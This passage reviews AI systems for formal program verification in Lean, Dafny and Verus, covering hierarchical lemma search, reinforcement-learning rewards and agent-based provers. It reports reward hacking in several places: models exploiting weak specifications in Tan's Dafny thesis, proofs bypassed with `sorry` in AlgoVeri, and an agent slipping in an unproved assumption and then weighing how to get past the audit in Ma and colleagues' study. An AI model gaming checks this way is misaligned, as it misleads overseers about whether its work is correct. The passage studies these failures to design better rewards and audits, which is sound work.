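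The gain for GPT-OSS-120B shows that the method does not depend on a specially trained model or a top commercial one. Part of Gemini-3-Flash's gain may come from GPT-5.2-Pro, which supplies the lemmas.

Neither comparison separates the effects of splitting and revision. The researchers could do this by skipping the first stage and sending the original theorem straight to completion, with the same time limit. If that reached, say, 40% with GPT-OSS-120B, most of the gain would come from revision.

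The trained model improves both stages. Compared with a baseline that uses GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash, it adds 3.8 percentage points when it takes over the splitting and 4.8 when it takes over the proving. When it does both, it adds 14.4 points, more than the 8.6 points from adding the separate gains. Li and colleagues conclude that the two abilities have adapted to each other, so that the model learns to propose the sort of lemma it can prove. This is plausible, since the model practised both tasks together. But the extra 5.8 points amount to 11 of the 189 problems, and the researchers do not report how much the results vary between runs.

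### What 32 runs reveal about the problems

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k independent runs. Goedel-Code-Prover's score on VERINA rises from 29.1% at pass@1 to 68.8% at pass@32. Specialised provers given 128 attempts did not exceed 25.5% on any of the benchmarks, so Goedel-Code-Prover is only slightly ahead of them with a single run, and most of its lead on VERINA depends on running the search many times.

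The rise also shows how uneven the problems are. If every problem had the same 29.1% chance of success in each run, the chance of 32 failures in a row would be

(1 − 0.291)^32 ≈ 0.00002,

and the system would almost certainly have proved all 189. In fact it left 59 unproved. Of these, 23 were false, but the other 36 had resisted all 32 runs without a counterexample.

The proved problems must also differ widely in their chance of success per run. Suppose that 29.1% is the average success rate over the 32 runs. All the successes come from the 68.8% of problems that the system proved at least once, so their average chance is 0.291/0.688, or 42%. If each had exactly that chance, the system would have proved 61% of the benchmark after four runs and 68% after eight, and further runs would have added almost nothing. But Li and colleagues report steady growth with no sign of levelling off. Some of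 these problems must therefore have a much lower chance, perhaps a few per cent per run, while the system proves others nearly every time. A problem with a 3% chance per run has a 62% chance of being proved at least once in 32 runs.

Repeated runs may help so much partly because a single run cannot correct its own bad splits. A fresh run decomposes the goal again, but it discards all the earlier work along with the false or awkward lemma. If the program could replace just the lemma that failed, it might reach the same result with fewer runs, though the published experiments do not test this.

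The success rate also rises with the number of completion rounds per run on all three benchmarks, and the lemmas keep getting simpler, by the footprint measure, as the number of splitting iterations increases. For someone trying to prove one particular theorem, the choice between longer runs and more runs depends on why the earlier runs failed. More rounds can finish a proof that is nearly right, but only a new split will help if a lemma is false.

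### The same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean

AlgoVeri's specifications match across proof tools, so the tools themselves can be compared. Zhao and colleagues had models write both the program and whatever the tool needed to verify it, and let them revise their answers after error messages. A language model acting as judge also rejected programs that did not implement the requested algorithm.

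| Model | Revision rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one attempt | 15 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten attempts | 15 each | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

Every model did best in Dafny. Gemini-3-Flash solved 31 problems in Dafny, 19 in Verus and six in Lean. The order of Verus and Lean is less clear. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same number of problems in both, and GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean than in Verus when it had ten attempts.

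The errors differ from tool to tool. With Dafny, the models usually produced valid code and could work on the logic. With Verus, they often wrote code that the tool could not parse. In Lean, they had to find the individual proof steps and sometimes made up tactics or lemmas. Matching the specifications across tools may also have put Lean at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues avoided recursive definitions in their specifications for dynamic programming and acknowledge that the shared form may be unnatural in Lean.

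The judge had a large effect on some of these results. GPT-5.3-Codex produced Lean solutions that compiled for 23.4% of the problems, but the judge rejected half of those solutions. Some rejected solutions in the benchmark bypassed the proof, for example with `sorry`. Others implemented something simpler than the task required, such as a union-find data structure without the step that makes it fast. A slow program can still have a valid proof if the specification covers only the output.

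Goedel-Code-Prover scored 62.3% on the same 77 problems, well above all of these figures, including those for Dafny. Li and colleagues, six of whom also worked on AlgoVeri, take this as evidence that repeated interaction with the proof assistant can make Lean competitive with solver-based tools. The result does show that Lean itself did not cause most of Gemini-3-Flash's failures, since a much smaller model found proofs for many of these specifications.

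The comparison with Dafny is weaker. Goedel-Code-Prover received a finished program for every problem and had 32 runs, whereas Gemini-3-Flash had to write its own programs and had one attempt with 15 revisions. Gemini-3-Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over those revisions, so a larger budget might have raised it further. A fair test would give both tools the same programs and computing budget, and let a search propose lemmas and invariants for Dafny as well.

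## Training one model to decompose and to prove

Goedel-Code-Prover uses the same 8-billion-parameter model for both stages of its search. Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a general open model, and trained it in two phases. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

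### Examples from larger models

Few verified Lean programs exist, so Li and colleagues had larger models create the training examples. They collected about 5,000 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and OpenCodeInstruct, a dataset for training code models. GPT-5.2 turned each problem into Lean and revised the result until it passed a syntax check and `quickcheck` found no counterexample. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash then split the theorems into lemmas and proved the lemmas.

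Li and colleagues kept a decomposition only if its decomposition score was above zero, which rules out invalid splits and those that do not simplify the goal. They kept a completion attempt only if Lean's kernel accepted the final proof. The training set contained 281,000 decomposition examples and 151,000 completion examples, or about 56 and 30 per problem. Each example has the same format as a step the model performs during the search.

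The filter also discards some good splits, like the human-written ones that scored zero in Li and colleagues' own test. In such splits, a useful lemma is at least as long as the goal, so the filtered data contains no examples of them for a model to train on.

### A graded score and a pass-or-fail result

In reinforcement learning, the reward for a decomposition is a score between 0 and 1, while the reward for a proof depends only on whether it passes. Li and colleagues write that if both rewards go into one objective, decomposition dominates the training and the model stops improving at proofs. They don't report measurements of this effect, but it is plausible given the training method.

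The method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times, and the training procedure compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

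Suppose the model proposes eight ways to split a theorem. Five fail a validity check and score 0, and the other three score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean of the eight scores is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.218.

| Proposals | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| five invalid splits | 0 | −0.69 each |
| one valid split | 0.2 | +0.23 |
| one valid split | 0.4 | +1.15 |
| one valid split | 0.6 | +2.06 |

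The model learns to prefer valid splits to invalid ones, and the best valid split to the other two. With a pass-or-fail reward, all three valid splits would have the same advantage, +1.29.

If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. For a pass-or-fail reward and a success probability of p per attempt, a group of K independent attempts has mixed results with probability

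1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

With K = 8, this is 99% for a lemma the model proves half the time, but only 8% for one it proves once in a hundred attempts. Hard lemmas therefore contribute little to training.

### How the hybrid training works

Li and colleagues use GRPO only for decomposition. For completion, the model keeps learning from examples, including new ones that it produces during training. Each training step has four parts:

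1. The model proposes eight decompositions for each of 64 problems, and the procedure turns their scores into advantages. It drops groups with a mean reward of 0 or 1.
2. The model tries to prove the new lemmas. If it fails on a lemma after a set number of attempts, a larger model tries instead.
3. The successful proofs become supervised examples. An update combines the GRPO objective with the objective of reproducing these proofs, which has a weight of 0.08.
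4. The new lemmas join the problem set, so the model can later practise splitting them further.

The third part, *supervised replay*, avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, because one proof from a larger model is enough to provide an example. The fourth part gradually adds simpler problems to the original theorems.

The run used 16 GPUs and lasted 100 steps, so the model proposed about 51,000 decompositions, less than a fifth of the number in the supervised data.

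In this scheme, the reward for a decomposition does not depend on whether the model later proves the lemmas. Random tests miss some false lemmas, and leaving out a hypothesis can raise the score, so reinforcement learning might encourage subtly false lemmas. Li and colleagues do not report how often such lemmas appear before and after reinforcement learning, which would show whether this happens.

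The training scheme is also relevant to their claim that the model's abilities to decompose and to prove adapted to each other. The model practises proving lemmas that it proposed itself, so its proving can adapt to its decomposition, but the reward does not directly encourage it to propose lemmas that it can prove.

Lean could also provide a graded reward for proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes training that uses Lean's feedback on each tactic as well as the final result. A proof that fails at its third tactic can then earn a different reward from one that fails at its first.

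### The gain from reinforcement learning

To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues ran the same search on VERINA with the model before and after this phase.

| Share of VERINA proved | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.9% | 44.9% | 53.9% | 66.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 46.0% | 57.1% | 68.8% |
| Gain in points | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

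The gain at 32 runs amounts to five of the 189 problems. Li and colleagues had the budget to do reinforcement learning only once, so they cannot say how much of the gain is due to chance, and they call it a modest refinement.

Repeating the search helped far more than reinforcement learning did. Going from one run to ten raised the supervised model's success rate by 18 points, an average of two points per extra run. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a single run by about two points.

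Supervised training also accounts for most of the model's lead over larger ones. With 32 runs each, it led GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash by 14.4 points, and it had 11.7 of those points before reinforcement learning. A small model can outperform the kind of models that produced its training data because it learns only from their successes. However, Li and colleagues did not test the original Qwen3-8B in the search, so the full effect of supervised training is unknown.

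Training as a whole made the decompositions simpler by the system's own measure. The average raw score fell by 34% on VERINA, 25% on CLEVER and 28% on AlgoVeri. Because the model was trained on this score, the drop shows that it learned its training task, but not that the lemmas became easier to prove.

The model's page on Hugging Face offers the trained weights under an open licence, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

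### Overlap with the test problems

Li and colleagues removed every training problem whose title or description exactly matched that of a problem in the three benchmarks, because a high score would mean little if the model had seen the test problems in training. They then stripped standard boilerplate from the programs and compared the benchmark programs with 4,277 training programs in two ways.

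First, they looked for long stretches of identical text. Thirteen of the 427 test programs shared at least 50 consecutive characters with a training program, three shared at least 100, and none shared 200. Second, they used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity. It flagged two VERINA problems, `maxProfit` and `isArmstrong`, with similarities of 0.997 and 0.964 out of 1. Li and colleagues inspected both pairs and found that the specifications or programs differed too much for a proof to carry over directly.

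These checks make it very unlikely that the model could copy finished proofs, but they are weaker evidence that the test problems were new to it. Exact matching on titles or descriptions misses reworded problems, and 200 identical characters could be most of a short VERINA program. VERINA and the training set both draw on LeetCode, which Li and colleagues give as the likely reason for the remaining similarity. The checks also do not cover the data used to train Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash.

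GPT-5.2 wrote the test programs for both CLEVER and AlgoVeri, as well as the Lean versions of the training problems, so the trained model may have had an advantage from training on code in GPT-5.2's style. But AlgoVeri had only one match at 50 characters, in a generic piece of Lean, so copied text cannot explain the model's success on that benchmark.

### Weak specifications as a source of reward

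Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, applied GRPO to Dafny with a model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to write a program from a specification, along with any annotations Dafny needed. The reward was 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 for anything else. Answers that changed the specification or made Dafny skip the proof also received 0.

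Training on 618 tasks raised the model's average reward on 265 other tasks from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Programs that compile but don't verify also earn a small reward, so between 53% and 58% of the answers verified at the peak.

Tan then read a sample of the answers and found that many exploited poor specifications. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, so the model's program returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that calculated the area the program was meant to find, and the model's program called that function. The check for cheating did not catch these answers because the model had not changed the specifications.

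Goedel-Code-Prover's training is less exposed to this problem because Li and colleagues give the model a finished program, which it cannot replace with a trivial one. `quickcheck` cannot detect a weak specification either, but the only effect is that the model practises on an easy theorem.

Tan tried to fix this by cleaning the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away, and Tan kept 1,149. The same kind of training then peaked at an average reward of only 0.247 on held-out tasks and ended at 0.097. The cleaner tasks were harder, so more groups probably contained only failures.

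In another experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts per task and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for success was 1 on the first attempt and fell by a quarter with each further attempt, to 0.42 on the fourth. Changing the specification or bypassing the proof carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan compares this with the earlier 9.7%, but that figure is the average reward for a smaller model with a single attempt.

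The model hardly learned to repair its mistakes. In 320 logged attempts at held-out tasks, it succeeded 90 times, and 87 of those successes came on the first try. After a failure in training, it often replaced its program with a nearly empty one.

### Recursive search without further training

Tan also built a recursive search in Lean around GPT-5.3 Codex, without training the model. This system, mentioned earlier, splits a goal only after a direct proof fails.

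Tan tested several versions on 26 tasks that an initial run had failed to solve. Unlike Li and colleagues' experiments, these tests help to separate the effects of splitting and revision.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Direct proof with up to five repairs | 12 |
| One level of splitting, little repair | 7 |
| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 |
| Recursive splitting | 11 |
| Recursive splitting, larger budget | 15 |
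| Full system with a model that reviews progress | 18 |

Splitting without much repair did worse than repair without splitting, and combining them worked best. But the set is small, and the full system cost about $133, compared with $19 for direct proof with repair. The advantage also disappeared on 30 harder theorems from the verification of a Rust cryptography library, where direct proof with repair solved three and the recursive system solved two.

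### Partial credit for partial proofs

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a graded reward for the proof itself. They train models as agents that can run a verifier (Dafny, or Nagini for Python programs), read its errors and revise their work for up to 20 turns. In *annotation repair*, the agent receives a correct program and writes the loop invariants and other annotations. In *code generation*, it also writes the program.

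The reward counts *proof obligations*, the separate conditions that the verifier has to establish. They fall into five categories, such as postconditions and safety conditions like staying within the bounds of an array. If category c has N_c obligations and the verifier reports e_c failures, the agent's result for that category is

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The *obligation ratio* is the weighted average of these results. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1 and safety conditions 0.5. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety conditions, and only one postcondition fails. The ratio is (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. Full verification adds a bonus of 2, so a complete proof is always worth much more than a partial one.

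The environment fixes the number of obligations before the agent starts, so the agent can't earn credit by adding the loop invariant `true` and proving it. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also take statements from a reference proof, hide them from the agent, and check whether the agent's annotations are strong enough to prove them.

A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for unproved assumptions. A partial proof that passes the audit scores between 0 and 1, and a program with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. A program that assumes what it should prove scores at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, failed the audit, depending on the model. After training, the rate fell to nearly zero for the largest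 model.

One episode shows why the audit has to overrule the verifier. The agent realised that no program could satisfy the specification it had received, so it added an unproved assumption and passed the verifier. After the audit penalised this, the agent considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The audit does not check whether the original specification is adequate, however, so it would have accepted the program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing.

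On DafnyBench, Ma and colleagues compared several ways of training a 35-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised, on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, pass or fail | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap in code generation to the groups in which every attempt fails. This is probably part of the reason, but the untrained model succeeded nearly as often on one task as on the other, and the pass-or-fail reward worked almost as well as the graded one for annotation repair.

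Ma and colleagues also trained the model on SWE-Proof, whose tasks describe the behaviour required by real repairs to Python projects. Its success rate rose from 56.3% to 100% in code generation and from 3.1% to 68.8% in annotation repair. In these tasks the agent verifies a separate Nagini model of the behaviour, not the projects' own code. The test sets have 58 to 129 tasks, and the paper reports the version of each model that did best on them, so the results look somewhat better than they would on fresh tasks. The Dafny-trained model also improved on Verus programs in Rust, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had not been trained on that language.

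Ma and colleagues divide the work between two models, whereas Li and colleagues use one for both jobs. They first train a specialist in annotation repair, then freeze it and use it to rewrite the annotations in the other model's programs. The reward is based on the better of the original and rewritten versions. On DafnyBench this raised the success rate in code generation from 88.7% to 93.5%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter specialist made no clear difference. Li and colleagues did not compare their shared model with two separately trained ones.

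Supervised training lowered the success rate in Ma and colleagues' study but accounts for much of Goedel-Code-Prover's performance. The difference probably comes from the training examples. Ma and colleagues trained their supervised model on several hundred finished proofs, which do not show what to do when an attempt fails. Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Code-Prover on 432,000 individual steps from the kind of search it would later perform.

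The gains from reinforcement learning differ just as sharply, at 27.4 points on DafnyBench code generation for Ma and colleagues and 2.7 on VERINA for Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues' model had already learned from those examples before reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Its reward measured the form of the lemmas. Ma and colleagues started without such preparation, rewarded progress towards the proof, and trained their largest models for 110 to 185 steps, each taking about an hour or more on 32 GPUs. Training Goedel-Code-Prover with a reward that depends on whether its lemmas are proved would help show which of these differences matters.

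## Agents that plan their own proof search

In Goedel-Code-Prover and Quarry, an ordinary program runs the search. It picks the next goal, prompts the model for lemmas, applies the checks and decides when to stop. Other systems leave those decisions to a general language model working as an *agent*, which calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. The agent can split a goal, test a lemma, retry a proof or drop an approach at any time. By October 2026, such agents had outscored Goedel-Code-Prover on all three of its benchmarks. How much of the improvement comes from the design rather than from stronger models is still disputed.

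### How EasyProver divides the work

Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5 model without training it further. A run starts with one agent and a Lean theorem whose statement the agent cannot change. The agent can edit files, run commands in a sandbox, inspect Lean's goals and errors, search for existing lemmas and try out tactics. It can also start a child agent.

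The parent agent gives each child agent a task, such as proving an auxiliary lemma or trying a different strategy. The child starts with an empty conversation, a private copy of the project and the same tools as its parent, so it can start children of its own. It returns a finished proof, a counterexample or partial findings. The parent receives each result at its next turn and can change its plan while the other children are still working.

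On FindSingleNumber, for example, the parent might give `result_once` to one child and `others_twice` to another. If the first child tries to use the false lemma `nonempty_has_single`, it may find and report the counterexample [1, 1]. The parent can then add the missing precondition to the lemma and send it out again. Goedel-Code-Prover cannot make that repair once completion has begun.

The empty conversation is meant to save space, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and failed proofs fill that space quickly. A child may need dozens of tool calls to prove a lemma, but the parent receives only the lemma and builds on it without reading the failed attempts.

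The tool that tries tactics in parallel also saves space by returning only a tactic that works. In one example, the successful tactic took up about 30 tokens, while the records of all the attempts took up about 30,000.

The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents in a single run, with at most 64 active at once. One computer cannot check Lean files fast enough for so many agents, so Ganguly and colleagues spread the checking over a pool of servers that keep Mathlib loaded. Loading the libraries takes tens of seconds, but a server that has already loaded them checks a typical request in about 0.2 seconds. The search ends when a proof passes the final acceptance check.

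Ganguly and colleagues compare this loosely to Monte Carlo tree search, except that EasyProver's parent reads what each child found instead of relying on average values. If a child reports that a lemma fails for [1, 1], the parent can see how to fix the lemma, which a low score would not show. However, the model may judge the branches badly and keep allocating resources to a hopeless one.

### Proved and resolved

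A task counts as *resolved* when a system proves or disproves the theorem. EasyProver's headline results use this measure. The table lists them next to the number of tasks Goedel-Code-Prover resolved, which is the sum of its proofs and refutations.

| Benchmark | EasyProver, one run | Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 of 189 | 153 of 189 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 | 62 of 77 |
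| CLEVER | 113 of 143 | 97 of 161 |
| NTP4VC | 597 of 600 | no result |

The other 18 CLEVER tasks do not translate to the version of Lean that EasyProver uses. Even if all of them counted as failures, EasyProver would have resolved 70% of the benchmark, compared with 60% for Goedel-Code-Prover.

NTP4VC is a collection of verification conditions from real-world software. EasyProver proved 588 of them and refuted nine. The best earlier result in Ganguly and colleagues' comparison was 3%, from a specialised prover with eight attempts per condition.

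These gains are large, but the table compares a frontier model with an 8-billion-parameter model, so it cannot show which search method is better.

VERINA has the longest record of scores, and two companies had done very well on it before EasyProver. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, which Ganguly and colleagues date to 2025, reports results for the company's mathematical prover, Aristotle. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of 100% for its agent, Aleph.

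| Date | System | Proved | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Best general model, one attempt | 4.9% | not reported |
| 2025 | Aristotle | 84.7% (160 tasks) | 96.8% (183 tasks) |
| March 2026 | Goedel-Code-Prover, 32 runs | 68.8% (130 tasks) | 81.0% (153 tasks) |
| May 2026 | Aleph | not stated | 100%, if refutations count |
| October 2026 | EasyProver, one run | not stated | 100% (189 tasks) |

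Ganguly and colleagues take the 4.9% from the work that introduced VERINA. It is slightly higher than the 3.6% for o4-mini given earlier.

Hierarchical search scored 68.8%, which was below Aristotle's earlier result. But in March 2026 it was new for a small open model to score that high.

One of Aristotle's refutations concerns a program that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle started a proof, noted a mistake, and switched to proving the opposite, using the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and k = 2 as a counterexample. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the postcondition requires the one that appears first in the list to come first in the result, but the program does not follow that order. Harmonic attributes the failure to the postcondition, which does not handle ties as intended.

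Aristotle refuted 23 of the original 189 theorems, so at most 166 (87.8%) are true. A score of 100% must therefore include refutations, unless someone corrected the faulty tasks first. Logical Intelligence does not explain how it counted, though it says the benchmark's authors confirmed the result. Aristotle left only six tasks unresolved, so VERINA could hardly distinguish between later systems. VeriSoftBench could still distinguish between systems in May 2026. On 100 of its tasks, Logical Intelligence reports 94% for Aleph and 69% for Aristotle.

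Some researchers also use VERINA to test systems that write both the program and the proof. Yao's agent, built around GPT-5.4, scored 96.3% on this combined task. Such a system can replace a faulty reference program with a correct one, so its score does not belong in the table.

### The case against a fixed strategy

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, argue that imposing a proof strategy on a model is "unnecessary, and limiting". Their system, Aria, gives a whole lemma to Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and lets the agent choose how to prove it. If Rocq rejects the proof, Aria returns the failed line, the error message and the goal at that point, and the agent tries again in the same conversation, up to 30 times. Aria also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds. It has no search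 tree, no tool for selecting lemmas and no rule for splitting goals.

Aria completed every proof in four tests run by Kan and colleagues. For three of the tests, they removed the human proofs from a Rocq project and had Aria write new ones without access to the web or the project's version history. The projects were Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory; RustBelt, which uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library; and reglang, which covers regular languages and finite automata. Experts may need days to prove one of Iris's harder lemmas. The fourth test used 72 lemmas from an unfinished port of Iris to Lean that had no Lean proofs yet.

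| Collection | Lemmas | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Iris in Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Earlier provers based on language models had proved only about one in eight of the reglang theorems. Aria took almost six hours to prove the hardest theorem, which concerns a construction for two-way automata.

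*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* adds a second large success for a simple design. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated 1,007 competitive programming problems from Rust into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. After a fixed sequence of automatic tactics had run, an agent received one theorem at a time, with three hours and up to 40 official checks, and had to work out for itself what the proof needed. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and none needed more than seven checks.

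The agents in these studies still split proofs into parts. For a program that reverses the digits of an integer, Opus 5.5 stated and proved a separate lemma that continuing from any state the loop reaches leads to the expected answer. Kan and colleagues likewise describe logs in which the agent breaks goals into subgoals, imitates the proofs of similar lemmas and abandons approaches that are not working. The disagreement is therefore about whether the model or a program around it should decide when to split a goal.

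Aria's results are weaker evidence on that question than they appear, because Kan and colleagues never ran Opus 4.7 inside a fixed strategy. The comparison on reglang therefore changes both the model and the method. Changing the model alone can have a very large effect. When VeriContest appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote an acceptable Verus proof for 13.95% of the problems with one attempt per problem. Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the benchmark's Verus test with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and the model failed on only one.

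Experts had also already divided the libraries Aria worked on into lemmas, and the agent can use all the earlier lemmas in a file when it starts on a new one. Much of the difficulty in FindSingleNumber was thinking of statements like `single_unique`, and people had already done a good deal of that work for Aria.

Kan and colleagues' own figures show that the division matters. The Lean port states part of Iris as 72 small lemmas, where the Rocq original has 49 larger ones. Aria's first-attempt success rate was 90.3% on the small lemmas and 75.5% on the large ones, and the average time per lemma fell from 149 to 97 seconds. The total time hardly changed, though, at about two hours in both cases. Smaller lemmas made failure less likely without reducing the overall work. (The two versions also use different proof assistants, which may account for some of the difference.)

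A weaker model may benefit more from a system that splits the proof for it. Kan and colleagues ran the open model Kimi K2.6 in the same system, and it proved all 40 lemmas in a file with short proofs. Across the wider library, it often failed on lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Opus 4.7 could write proofs of more than 200 lines. This fits the earlier result for GPT-OSS-120B, which proved more than twice as many VERINA tasks with hierarchical search as it did by generating whole proofs.

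A fixed rule can also save money when every design succeeds. Serbanuta and colleagues reran their whole benchmark, trying each theorem first with a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, and using Opus 5.5 only where Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although some Luna sessions had no recorded cost.

EasyProver falls between the two positions. Its recursive structure encourages the model to delegate, but the model decides whether and how to do so. The results don't clearly support either position, because Ganguly and colleagues did not test the components separately or test the same model with plain Lean tools. They explain that each variant would have required another full run over the benchmarks.

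### A tree search on the same budget

Yao came closer to a fair test by giving different designs the same model and budget. The baseline is the single agent described earlier, which solved 95.0% of 423 tasks within 50 calls to GPT-5.4. Yao compared it with two kinds of *agent-guided tree search*. Both use a parent agent instead of a numerical score to choose which branch to extend, and subagents to work on the proofs. Calls by the parent and its subagents all count towards the same limit of 50.

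In the first kind, the branches are partial proofs. The parent agent starts several subagents and gives each different advice. Each subagent has five turns and then reports what it tried and what stopped it. The parent can adopt a partial proof as the new starting point, including its unfinished lemmas, or return to an earlier one. This search solved only 67.8% of the tasks. The subagents did not inherit one another's library searches, so they repeated them. In the first round, they submitted about one proof each and made 11.5 searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the single agent.

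In the second kind, each branch is a whole conversation. The parent can continue an earlier subagent's conversation or start a new subagent with access to everything the earlier one found. The final version solved 88.2% of tasks with about 55,000 tokens per task, but the single agent did better with about 52,000.

The hardest 62 tasks, which concern arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography, give a more even picture:

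| Model calls | Single agent | Tokens per task | Tree search | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 46,000 | 22.6% | 38,000 |
| 20 | 32.3% | 94,000 | 35.5% | 72,000 |
| 30 | 67.7% | 123,000 | 51.6% | 101,000 |
| 40 | 83.9% | 135,000 | 64.5% | 123,000 |
| 50 | 87.1% | 139,000 | 72.6% | 141,000 |

Up to about 100,000 tokens, the tree search solved more tasks than the single agent with the same token budget. At 123,000 tokens the two were almost level, and beyond that the single agent solved more. Yao suggests that a single agent tends to stay with its first idea for too long, which would explain its slow start, and that a parent's decisions interrupt the long series of small corrections that the hardest proofs need. Both explanations are plausible, but no experiment tested them separately.

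EasyProver's subagents start with empty conversations, which Ganguly and colleagues consider a strength but Yao found wasteful. Different budgets may explain the disagreement. A subagent with five turns can use most of them looking up lemmas that another subagent has already found. In a run with hundreds of subagents, these repeated searches matter less than keeping thousands of failed steps out of the parent's conversation.

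### Choosing a program that is easy to prove

All the provers compared on VERINA in the table above receive a finished program. When the model also writes the program, it can choose one that is easier to prove correct, because two correct programs for the same task can need very different proofs. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Goedel-Code-Prover, presents an agent that plans the program and its proof together before writing either.

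Their example is a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no element be larger. Here are two correct programs, with names changed from the original:

```lean
def maxRec : (xs : List Int) → xs ≠ [] → Int
  | [a], _ => a
  | a :: b :: t, _ => max a (maxRec (b :: t) (by simp))

def maxFold (xs : List Int) (_ : xs ≠ []) : Int :=
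  xs.foldl max xs.head!
```

On [3, 5, 4], `maxRec` finds the largest number in [5, 4] and compares it with 3. `maxFold` starts with 3 and goes through the list from the left, keeping the largest number so far.

The proof for `maxRec` has the same recursive structure as the program. By induction, the result of `maxRec` on [5, 4] is in that list and at least as large as both elements. Taking the maximum of that result and 3 gives a number with the same two properties for the whole list.

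The same induction fails for `maxFold`. An induction hypothesis about [5, 4] describes a run that starts with its first element, 5. The actual run reaches [5, 4] with 3 as the largest number so far, so the hypothesis does not apply. The prover first needs a more general lemma: for any starting number s and any list ys, the result is either s or an element of ys, and it is at least as large as s and every element of ys. Nothing in the specification suggests this lemma. It is needed only because of how `maxFold` works, much as `scan_finds_single` had to cover every remaining part of the list.

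An agent that writes `maxFold` first may discover the missing lemma only after its proof fails. P³ requires a plan that names the algorithm, the library functions, the form of the induction and the auxiliary lemmas. The model compares several plans and chooses the one it expects to need the smallest proof. It then writes the program and an outline of the proof, and uses Lean's errors to fill the gaps. If a proof needs a lemma or an algorithm that is not in the plan, the model revises the plan.

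Li and colleagues compared P³ with a plain Lean agent and with an agent instructed to write the program first. Each agent had at most $30 and three hours per task. They tested four models on VERINA, AlgoVeri and Lean4Commit0, a new set of 108 tasks based on open-source libraries. P³ solved the most tasks in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, beating the better of the other two agents by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

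A further test with Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether any kind of planning would have had the same effect. The "planned program" column shows the results when the agent planned the program but was not allowed to think ahead about the proof.

| Benchmark | Plain agent | Program first | Planned program, then proof | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 68.8% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri | 39.0% | 40.3% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
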